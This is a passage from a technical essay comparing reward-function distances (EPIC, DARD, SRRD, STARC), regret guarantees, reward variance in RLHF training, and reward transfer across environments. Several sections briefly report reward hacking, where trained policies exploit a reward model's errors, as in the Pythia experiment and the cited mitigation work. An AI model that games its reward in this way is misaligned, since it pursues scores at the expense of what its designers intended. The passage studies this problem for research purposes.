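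- S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ the states that follow S₂.

The first line of averages, up to R(S₃, A, S₄), resembles EPIC and DARD. It cancels the potentials of s and s′ but leaves those of S₁ to S₄, which may not cancel each other because the sets can differ. Each of the four remaining terms cancels one of these potentials. These terms also introduce potentials for S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. SRRD then uses the Pearson distance, like EPIC and DARD.

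The cancellation is exact if we know all the rewards in the formula. Most of the terms use steps that follow the environment's dynamics, so a limited sample is likely to contain them. The last two terms can pair states that never follow each other, but the sample will usually contain some of the steps they need. For example, S₃ normally includes all of S₂, so the steps from S₂ to S₆ are among those from S₃ to S₆.

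Nyanhongo and colleagues also compare how much shaping each method might leave in. Let M be the largest absolute value of the potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. If the sample contains nearly all the steps that the dynamics allow, they prove that the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

The comparison between DARD and SRRD is less favourable to SRRD than it looks. The relative error is the leftover shaping divided by the product of Z and the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has twice as many terms as DARD, so its bound could be half as large even if it left just as much shaping behind.

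### What to count as equivalent

The table compares the four methods. All of them also need the discount.

| Distance | Changes it treats as no difference | What it needs from the environment | Main cost of estimating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping and positive scaling | no dynamics, but rewards for steps between any two states | one reward evaluation for each pair of a compared step and an averaging sample |
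| DARD | at least shaping and positive scaling | a known or learned model of the dynamics | for each compared step, the square of the number of next states sampled |
| SRRD | shaping and positive scaling, though only approximately with missing data | a sample of steps | for each compared step, the square of the number of averaging samples |
| STARC with VAL | shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling | samples of next states | a value function for each reward |

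EPIC and STARC differ in which rewards they treat as equivalent, so neither is simply more accurate than the other. In the earlier example with two exits, rewards of 8 at both exits have the same average as rewards of 10 and 2, so the STARC distance between them is 0. The EPIC distance is positive because it reflects a difference that doesn't matter here but would matter if the exits' probabilities changed.

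Gleave and colleagues make a similar point with two rewards in a small gridworld. The same route is optimal under both if every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so they are not equivalent under EPIC.

The EPIC distance can also be small when two rewards differ in a way that matters here. With the same settings as before, the EPIC distance between the original two-route reward and the reward with 2 subtracted from every step out of A or B is 0.02, while the STARC distance is the maximum. The EPIC distance would be zero if the subtraction also applied to steps from the end state, because it would then be a constant shift. EPIC doesn't account for the two routes ending after different numbers of steps.

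Skalse and colleagues don't see STARC's dependence on the dynamics as much of a limitation, because we can calculate the distance in whatever environment we plan to use the reward in. We can do this if we know the environment or can sample from it. If we only know that it will be one of several, we could calculate a STARC distance in each and look at the largest. If we know nothing about it, a distance like EPIC is the safer choice, though it can treat equivalent rewards as different. For example, the earlier pair of rewards that swapped 1 and 0.5 rank all policies alike under any dynamics, but EPIC gives them a positive distance.

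We can adapt the recipe to other uses in the same way. Positive scaling doesn't change any of the four distances, so a reward is at distance 0 from its double. But in training with a fixed KL penalty, doubling the reward changes the best policy. For that use, we should canonicalise but not normalise, so that the distance still depends on the scale of the reward.

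## What a small distance guarantees

A learned reward that is 0.05 away from the true one is close enough if the regret is low, where regret is the true return we lose by choosing policies with the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret, and complete if a large value means that high regret is possible.

### Soundness and completeness

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns they give to a policy. Take any two policies for which the learned reward scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, so J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

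J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return we lose by moving from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst true returns, so the inequality limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. U may depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. If π₁ is the policy before training and π₂ the policy after, the inequality limits how much training can reduce the true return, provided training hasn't lowered the learned return.

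A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair of policies has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The definition of completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards if, under each of them, all policies have the same return. Without completeness, two rewards could be far apart even though using one instead of the other would lose almost no return.

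Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. We can check this in the three-route example, where the long route returns 9, the short route 8 and the crash −100. Subtracting 2 from every step changes these returns to 5.2, 6 and −102, and the changed reward is at a STARC distance of 0.0144 from the original. The worst mistake we could make with the changed reward is to switch from the long route to a policy that takes the short route 99.26% of the time and crashes otherwise. Both return 5.2 under the changed reward, but under the original they return 9 and 7.2, a loss of 1.8, or 1.7% of the original returns' range of 109. In this problem, the bounds hold for any two rewards with U = 1.16 and L = 0.5, so a distance of 0.0144 means that the worst possible loss is between 0.7% and 1.7% of the range.

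The proof of soundness starts from two rewards that differ by at most ε at any step. Their returns for any policy then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If we switch to a policy whose return under the second reward is at least as high, the return under the first reward can fall by at most twice this amount, because the two returns can differ by that much for each policy. This bounds the loss for the standardised rewards, and we multiply by the size of the original reward's canonical form to get the bound for the original reward. The canonical form has no shaping or successor redistribution, so it can be large only if the returns of different policies are far apart. We can therefore replace its size with a constant times the range of returns.

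Completeness follows from the geometry of policies. Expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, so each reward defines a direction in the space of these counts. If two rewards have different directions, we can find two policies that have equal expected return under one reward but not under the other, like the long route and the mixture above. The larger the angle between the rewards, the larger the loss we can find this way.

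### How EPIC can bound regret without being sound

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC. If π_A and π_B are the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B, then following π_B instead of π_A loses at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

by R_A. Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. At no time may either policy take a step with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If the coverage distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

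This can make the bound very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, K can be 4,096, which makes the bound about 1.3 million times the product of the reward's size and the EPIC distance. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 40, so the bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below about 0.00003. K is smaller if the coverage distribution leaves out implausible steps.

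Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from best policies to all pairs of policies, but they prove that EPIC isn't sound. The two results are compatible because EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward, while soundness requires a bound that scales with the range of returns. A reward can be large even if all policies have almost the same return.

The short route again has two exits (north 75% of the time, south 25%), and the long route always ends at the north exit. We compare the usual rewards of 8, 0 and 10 with their negatives, which rank all policies in the opposite order. We then add 1,000 to both rewards when the short route leads north and subtract 3,000 from both when it leads south. The average change is 0, so this is successor redistribution and no expected return changes. The table shows how this affects the EPIC distance under uniform distributions over the four states.

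| Change at the north and south exits | EPIC distance | Range of returns × distance | Size of first reward × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| +1,000 and −3,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 10 |
| +10,000 and −30,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 10 |

In every row, following the second reward means taking the short route instead of the long one, which loses 1, the entire range of returns. Soundness would require this loss to be at most U times the third column, but any fixed U fails once the changes are large enough. EPIC's bound uses the last column, which hardly shrinks. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 2, the maximum, in all three rows.

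Skalse and colleagues argue that we should measure losses against the range of returns, because we want to know how much we might lose compared with how much we could have had. I think they are right for a known environment. But EPIC's small distance would be appropriate if the environment changed so that the two exits were equally likely. With the changes of 1,000 and 3,000, both rewards would make the short route about 1,000 worse than the long one, so they would agree on what matters most. The extended bound for EPIC holds with the same constant under any dynamics, whereas a STARC distance limits regret only in the environment for which we calculated it.

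The earlier pair of rewards that swap 1 and 0.5 shows that EPIC isn't complete either. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee some regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same return, so none has any regret.

Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues show that it isn't complete, using an environment in which the agent always moves around the same loop of three states. Two rewards that are 0 on every possible step there can have a positive DARD distance because they differ on impossible steps.

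### How well the distances track regret

The theorems give no values for U and L in problems of realistic size, so they don't show which distance is most informative in practice. Skalse and colleagues tested this on 192 random problems with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and measuring distance, and compared 223 pseudometrics in total, including regret itself.

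For each problem, they generated 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are almost always nearly unrelated, so they moved from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons at a wide range of distances. For each comparison, they calculated how much return an optimal policy for one reward loses under the other, as a share of the range of returns, then did the same in the other direction and averaged the two losses. The table shows how strongly some of the distance measures correlated with this regret.

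| Canonicalisation | Normalisation | Final distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | Euclidean | 0.304 |
| none | Euclidean length | Euclidean | 0.618 |
| EPIC | Euclidean length | Euclidean | 0.778 |
| DARD | Euclidean length | Euclidean | 0.782 |
| VAL | Euclidean length | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| VAL | sum of absolute values | sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |
| VAL | none | Euclidean | 0.146 |
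| EPIC | largest value, weighted by probability | largest difference, unweighted | 0.052 |

Normalising and canonicalising both help, and VAL does better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance. But the normalisation and distance can matter more than the canonicalisation. In the last row, changing them reduces EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, probably because the normalisation ignores impossible steps, while a single impossible step can account for the whole distance. The same normalisation and distance give 0.816 with VAL, because its canonical reward doesn't depend on the next state and so can't produce a large difference on impossible steps alone.

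The design of the experiment puts EPIC at a disadvantage. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, but every reward also had random values on the impossible steps, and the standard version of EPIC gave those steps equal weight. When Skalse and colleagues weighted steps by their probability in both the normalisation and the final distance, EPIC's correlation rose to 0.823, closing more than half of the gap to VAL's 0.856. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a method that isn't a STARC metric. It removes shaping but not successor redistribution, and it weights steps by their probability in the final distance. Removing redistribution may therefore help mainly by reducing the influence of steps that rarely or never happen.

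The results also compare only optimal policies, so they concern a milder kind of regret than the theorems do. The 49,152 comparisons aren't independent, because each group of 16 shares a starting reward and lies along one line. Differences as small as 0.873 against 0.876 aren't a good basis for a choice.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling. They compared the true reward with four others:

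| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| true reward with random potential shaping | 0.8968 |
| true reward with a second, less important target | 1.2570 |
| random reward | 1.3778 |
| negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the first is 0.8968 when it should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the last estimate, the distance between a reward and its negative, is 1.706 when it should be 2. Noise in the canonical rewards would explain both errors, since it weakens any correlation between them and so pulls every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. The two estimates correspond to correlations of 0.60 and −0.46, when the true correlations are 1 and −1.

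We can still rank these four rewards despite the errors. But if a newly learned reward had an estimated distance of 0.9, we couldn't tell whether it differed from the true reward in an important way or only by shaping.

### Which claims about distance are meaningful

We can apply the test of meaningfulness to the distances themselves. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two sound and complete distances, d₁ and d₂, agree up to constant factors. In a given environment there are positive numbers ℓ and u such that, for all pairs of rewards,

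ℓ · d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u · d₁.

Skalse and colleagues describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. It does settle the case where the distance is 0. If one sound and complete distance between two rewards is 0, so are all the others, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. Similarly, if a sequence of learned rewards converges to the true reward under one of these distances, it converges under all of them.

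Ratios of STARC distances are not meaningful, because they depend on which STARC metric is used. The angle between two canonical rewards is a STARC metric, and so is the Euclidean distance between them after normalising. Unrelated rewards are 90° apart and opposite rewards are 180° apart, a ratio of 2. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 1.41 and 2, a ratio of 1.41.

The choice of metric can even change which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. The table lists the returns of three rewards for the three-route problem. I calculated one STARC distance using Euclidean lengths and another using absolute values. The absolute-value version did slightly better in the experiment.

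| Reward | Returns: long, short, crash | Euclidean distance from true reward | Absolute distance from true reward | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2, 1, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Learned reward P | 1, 0, −1 | 0.332 | 0.333 | 30% |
| Learned reward Q | 7, 13, −20 | 0.360 | 0.317 | 35% |

P is closer by the Euclidean distance, but Q is closer by the absolute distance, even though Q makes the wrong route best. Both distances are sound and complete, so we can't use those properties to choose between them. The choice wouldn't matter if one reward were much further away than the other. Specifically, if P's distance under d₁ is more than u/ℓ times Q's, then P is also further away under d₂.

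Two sound and complete distances can rank the same pairs of rewards in different orders, so such a distance isn't even ordinal and doesn't fit any of the usual scale types. But all sound and complete distances assign zero to the same pairs. "These rewards are 0.33 apart" reports the result of a particular measurement, which others can check if we name the metric and the environment.

The last column of the table doesn't have this problem. The largest possible loss, as a share of the range of true returns, stays the same if we shape, redistribute or rescale either reward. In a small problem with known dynamics, we can calculate it directly by linear programming. It isn't symmetric, because we treat one of the rewards as true, but it measures how much we could lose by relying on a learned reward, without unknown constants.

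### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All of these methods need a second reward for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing the reward with a person's judgments instead. The person ranks some paths, or lotteries over paths, and we rank the same ones by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the agreement between the two rankings:

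(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In their example, a self-driving car can complete its journey (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

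The problem appears only when the lottery is included. Any negative return for a crash would otherwise give perfect agreement, but with the lottery, the return for a crash must be below −90 for staying parked to be the better choice.

The coefficient depends only on the order of expected returns, so positive scaling doesn't change it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in tasks that never end, shaping doesn't change it either if the alternatives in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, we could reverse a comparison by giving one starting state a large potential.

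In their user study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 paths, with video clips. They made their choices under three conditions, with the reward functions alone, with the coefficients added, and with the coefficients and a chart of the rankings added.

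| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time weren't, and the times didn't include the work of producing the ranking. Instead of asking a human expert for that ranking, Muslimani and colleagues ranked the paths by how long the agent avoided hunger, and then judged the trained policies by the same measure. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people choose a reward when the ranking is correct. A real expert might rank paths inconsistently or overlook something important.

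A high coefficient doesn't limit regret, because it depends on the number of mistakes and not their size. Suppose a reward ranks 12 paths correctly except that it puts the worst one, a crash, at the top. A policy trained on this reward would try to crash, even though the reward gets just 11 of the 66 pairs wrong and its coefficient is (55 − 11)/66 ≈ 0.67, the same as in the driving example.

The coefficient also depends on which paths we include. Muslimani and colleagues recommend paths with clearly different behaviour. In their grid world, coefficients from 12 paths correlated strongly with those from 1,200, but larger tasks may need many more than 12.

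### Applying the guarantees

Even when we have no true reward, we can compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards that come from different methods or data, on the assumption that a larger group is more likely to be correct. I think a group's size is weak evidence unless the methods make different assumptions. Methods that all assume the same wrong discount, for example, may make the same mistake. Nyanhongo and colleagues use distances in a way that doesn't depend on any reward being correct. They infer rewards from the behaviour of several agents and use the distances between those rewards to work out which agent produced a new piece of behaviour.

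The guarantees for STARC also assume finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues extend their bound for EPIC to continuous problems whose rewards change smoothly, but Skalse and colleagues leave the equivalent for STARC to future work. Because soundness covers every pair of policies, it may rule out a learned reward for a mistake that no training method would make. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition of regret could allow more permissive distances.

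A guarantee of this kind would be valuable for language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) says their training rests on the premise that increasing a good proxy reward should also increase the true one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model can lead to worse results within a given training budget.

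When a whole answer counts as one action, a STARC distance is easy to estimate, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each answer. Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so equal weights would make the distance depend almost entirely on answers that no policy gives. If we weight answers by how often the current model gives them, the distance will hardly reflect rare answers that training might make common. In EPIC's bound, K must be at least a million if training turns a one-in-a-million answer into one the model always gives.

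In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used part of STARC's method. They repeatedly collected new comparisons, retrained a reward model on them and trained a language model with it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of humans. To compare this model with the much smaller learned reward models, they rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, citing STARC. They then measured how far apart the two sets of scores were using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions. In all four rounds, the discrepancy eventually rose as the language model moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

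This measure doesn't have STARC's guarantees, because it compares only how often each score occurs, not which answers receive it. If one model scores three equally common answers −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1, the two distributions are identical and the discrepancy is 0, although the models rank the answers in opposite orders. The discrepancy can also be positive for equivalent rewards, because Wolf and colleagues standardise scores across all prompts together. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore changes the distribution of scores but not the ranking of policies. A discrepancy that rises during training is a sign that the two models are diverging, but a small one doesn't show that the learned reward is safe to optimise.

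## What equal policy rankings do not guarantee

Two rewards that rank all policies the same way have the same best policies, but training on one can take much longer than training on the other. Their rankings can also differ once the environment changes, and one may be far easier for a person to read when checking for mistakes.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin, Wang and colleagues studies the speed of training under a weaker kind of agreement than equal policy rankings. A reward model is perfectly accurate if it orders every pair of answers to a prompt as the true reward does, but it may still rank some policies incorrectly. Its reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt, which is low when the policy's usual answers all score about the same.

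Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each, and answer C once in 1,000 tries.

| Reward | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Accurate model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.004 |
| Inaccurate model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 |

Most language-model training uses policy gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps that raise the average reward. Here they make A more common and B less common, at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores. The gap is 0.02 for the accurate model and 2 for the inaccurate one, so the true reward at first rises 100 times as fast with the inaccurate model. The difference in speed doesn't come from the units, since both models' scores run from −1 to 1.

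Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds whether we measure progress by the learned reward or the true one, and with or without a KL penalty. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, and its higher derivatives are also small, so the slope can't steepen quickly.

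Two further theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with a model that gets almost every pair wrong can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else. The second theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the starting policy. If one model rewards only answer y and another rewards only an equally good answer z, a policy that often gives y and almost never gives z learns quickly from the first model and slowly from the second. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

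These theorems are about slow training. *MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result, that under a basic policy gradient method the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It uses this result to choose training prompts. If every attempt gets the same return, the policy gradient carries no information about which action was better, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes.

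### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. An existing reward model served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. They trained five reward models on these labels, using different mixtures of Pythia's answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth reward was the true one with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps each prompt's answers in the right order. To put all the rewards on one scale, they subtracted each one's average score and divided by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts.

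| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

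Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. After one epoch, which here covered half of the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

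This advantage didn't last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors. The accurate models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

The correlation of 0.834 comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance. In variations of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94 in the main experiment and between 0.29 and 0.89 in the variations.

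The shrunken reward also doesn't rank all policies as the true reward does, since that would require the same multiplier for every prompt. It gives the policy almost nothing to learn from on half the prompts, and dividing all scores by one standard deviation can't correct this. GRPO could correct it, because it divides each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation, but this would also discard any real differences in importance between prompts.

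Putting rewards on one scale can make training faster with one reward than with another that ranks all policies the same way. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.5, so dividing by it turns each gap of 1 into a gap of 2. If we first add 10 to the rewards for both answers to the second prompt, the standard deviation is about 5 and the gaps become 0.2. This prompt-dependent shift doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes the first gradient step a tenth as large. In one variation, Razin and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing by the spread of rewards within prompts. The correlation between the original variance and the gain in true reward was then 0.28, compared with 0.41 for the same language model under the usual scaling.

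Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than one increases their variance, but it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues point out that it also amplifies the noise in the updates. Their optimiser, Adam, adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradients, so it would cancel much of the constant's effect.

They also trained several language models on four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of them.

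| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the best result for one version of Llama and the worst for the other. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models, and the scores it assigned rose the most during training. But it was the least accurate on their answers, so the gains in true reward were smaller.

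### When a correct ranking of answers misdirects training

GRPO and similar methods make answers that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that reward hacking often happens because the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of the average.

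A reward model can rank all the answers correctly and still lead training to change an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 0, 4 and 10. Their average is 4.67, so training should make the middle answer less common. If the learned rewards are the square roots, 0, 2 and 3.16, the average is 1.72, and training at first makes the middle answer more common. This can't happen if the true and learned rewards rank all policies alike, because they then differ only by a constant added to a prompt's scores and a positive multiplier, and neither moves an answer across the average.

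Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each answer's reward across the average. Their method gives less weight to answers that a small change would move. In most of their tests, it had a higher win rate than the alternatives, as judged by a stronger reward model.

### How shaping changes learning

People use potential shaping because it can change how fast an agent learns. *EvIL* (2024) explains that, in theory, shaping affects only how quickly training reaches the best policy. In practice, an agent may stop improving before it gets there.

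In the original two-route example, the short route gives a reward of 8, and the long route gives 0 and then 10. Suppose an agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action, and every estimate starts at 0. It always takes the action with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they tie. After each step, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the best estimate at the next state.

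If this agent tries the short route first, that route's estimate becomes 8 and the agent never tries the long one. If it tries the long route first, it learns that the last step is worth 10, but the estimate for the first step is still 0. That estimate rises to 9 only if the agent chooses the long route again. The agent therefore settles on the worse route three times in four.

Now we shape the reward with potentials of 9 at A and 10 at B, the best returns available from those states. The reward for the short route becomes −1, and both steps of the long route give 0, so the immediate reward for the first choice now reflects its later consequences. Once the agent has tried the short route, it prefers the long one, so it always settles on the better route.

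*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding a constant to the potentials can change how well shaping works, depending on the agent's initial estimates and the original rewards. If we subtract 10 from both potentials here, the short route's reward becomes 9 and the long route's rewards become 1 and 10. The agent now settles on the worse route half the time, although all three versions of the reward rank policies in the same order.

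Changing the agent's initial estimates can have the same effect as shaping. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes Wiewiora's 2003 result that, given the same sequence of experiences, an agent that learns from shaped rewards follows the same policies as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with the potentials as its estimates. The paper also cites work showing that some kinds of shaping provably speed up learning for agents that learn a model of their environment.

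For a language model whose whole answer counts as one action, shaping adds a constant to every score for a prompt. This doesn't change the average policy gradient update, but it can make individual updates much noisier. Suppose two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. Sampling the better answer raises its log-odds by 0.5 units and sampling the other has no effect, so the average change is 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards makes the changes 50.5 and −50, which still average 0.25. Subtracting the average reward first makes both changes 0.25, so methods that do this avoid the extra noise.

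### When the environment changes

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount whatever the dynamics, so it preserves the policy ranking in any environment with the same discount. A different discount can change the ranking. Earlier, we used γ = 0.9 to shape the two-route rewards into 3 for the short route and 13 followed by −10 for the long one. At γ = 0.7, the short route has the higher original return (8 versus 7), but the long route has the higher shaped return (6 versus 3).

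Successor redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average, gives no such protection against new dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can leave the learned reward almost unconstrained. Choose any number L(s, a) for each action in each state. For any original reward and any two sets of dynamics, there is a redistributed reward R₂ that has the same averages as the original under the old dynamics, while under the new ones

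E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a)

for every action whose next-state probabilities have changed.

To see why, take the short route with two exits again (north 75% of the time, south 25%), and suppose the exits become equally likely in deployment. Let n and s be the rewards at the two exits. To keep the training average at 8 and make the deployment average L, we need

0.75n + 0.25s = 8 and 0.5n + 0.5s = L.

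These equations have the solution n = 16 − L and s = 3L − 16, whatever L is.

| North exit | South exit | Average in training | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| −84 | 284 | 8 | 100 |
| 116 | −316 | 8 | −100 |

The long route is worth 9 in both environments. If the first row is the true reward and the third is the learned one, the two rank policies identically in training, but in deployment the learned reward ranks the wrong route highest. The general proof uses the same two equations, which always have a solution because two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

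The theorem places no limit on the size of rewards, and a small change in the dynamics can greatly change a route's average reward only if the rewards are large. If the chance of the north exit falls only from 75% to 74%, raising the short route's average from 8 to 100 requires rewards of −2,292 and 6,908. But even if all rewards are between −100 and 100, the same change can raise the average from 8 to 9.2, enough to overtake the long route.

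Skalse and colleagues conclude that demonstrations in one environment can't guarantee a reward that works in another, for example when we learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot. Even if we know the exact expected return that follows every action, reward can still be redistributed among an action's possible next states without changing that return. Noisy comparisons of complete paths narrow down the reward further because people can see which exit the agent reached, but these comparisons can't determine the rewards for steps the agent could never take in training.

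### Learning a reward that transfers

If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but transfer can still fail. Suppose we learn the shaped rewards of 3, 13 and −10 from demonstrations in the original two-route environment. In a new environment, the first step of the long route reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends the process.

Under the true reward, the long route is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so the short route is better by 3.5. Under the learned reward, the long route is worth 13 − 4.5 = 8.5, compared with 3 for the short route. The reward of 13 includes a bonus for reaching B, and the agent now receives that bonus whether or not it gets there. A reward that depended on the next state could give the bonus only on arrival, which would keep the ranking correct.

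Demonstrations in both environments can resolve the ambiguity, much as demonstrations with two discounts did earlier. Again, let r₁ be the reward for the short route, and r₂ and r₃ those for the two steps of the long one. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the long route 73% of the time in the first environment and 3% of the time in the second. From these frequencies we can work out that

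r₂ + 0.9r₃ − r₁ = 1 and r₂ + 0.45r₃ − r₁ = −3.5.

Subtracting gives r₃ = 10, and then r₂ − r₁ = −8. The only change still possible is adding the same constant to r₁ and r₂, which affects all policies equally.

The environments need to differ enough. In this example, an error of 0.1 in one of the estimated leads changes r₃ by 0.22. If the agent still reached B 99% of the time in the second environment, the same error would change r₃ by 11. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses angles between sets of rewards to measure how much two environments differ in this respect. It gives conditions under which a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics, and other conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics.

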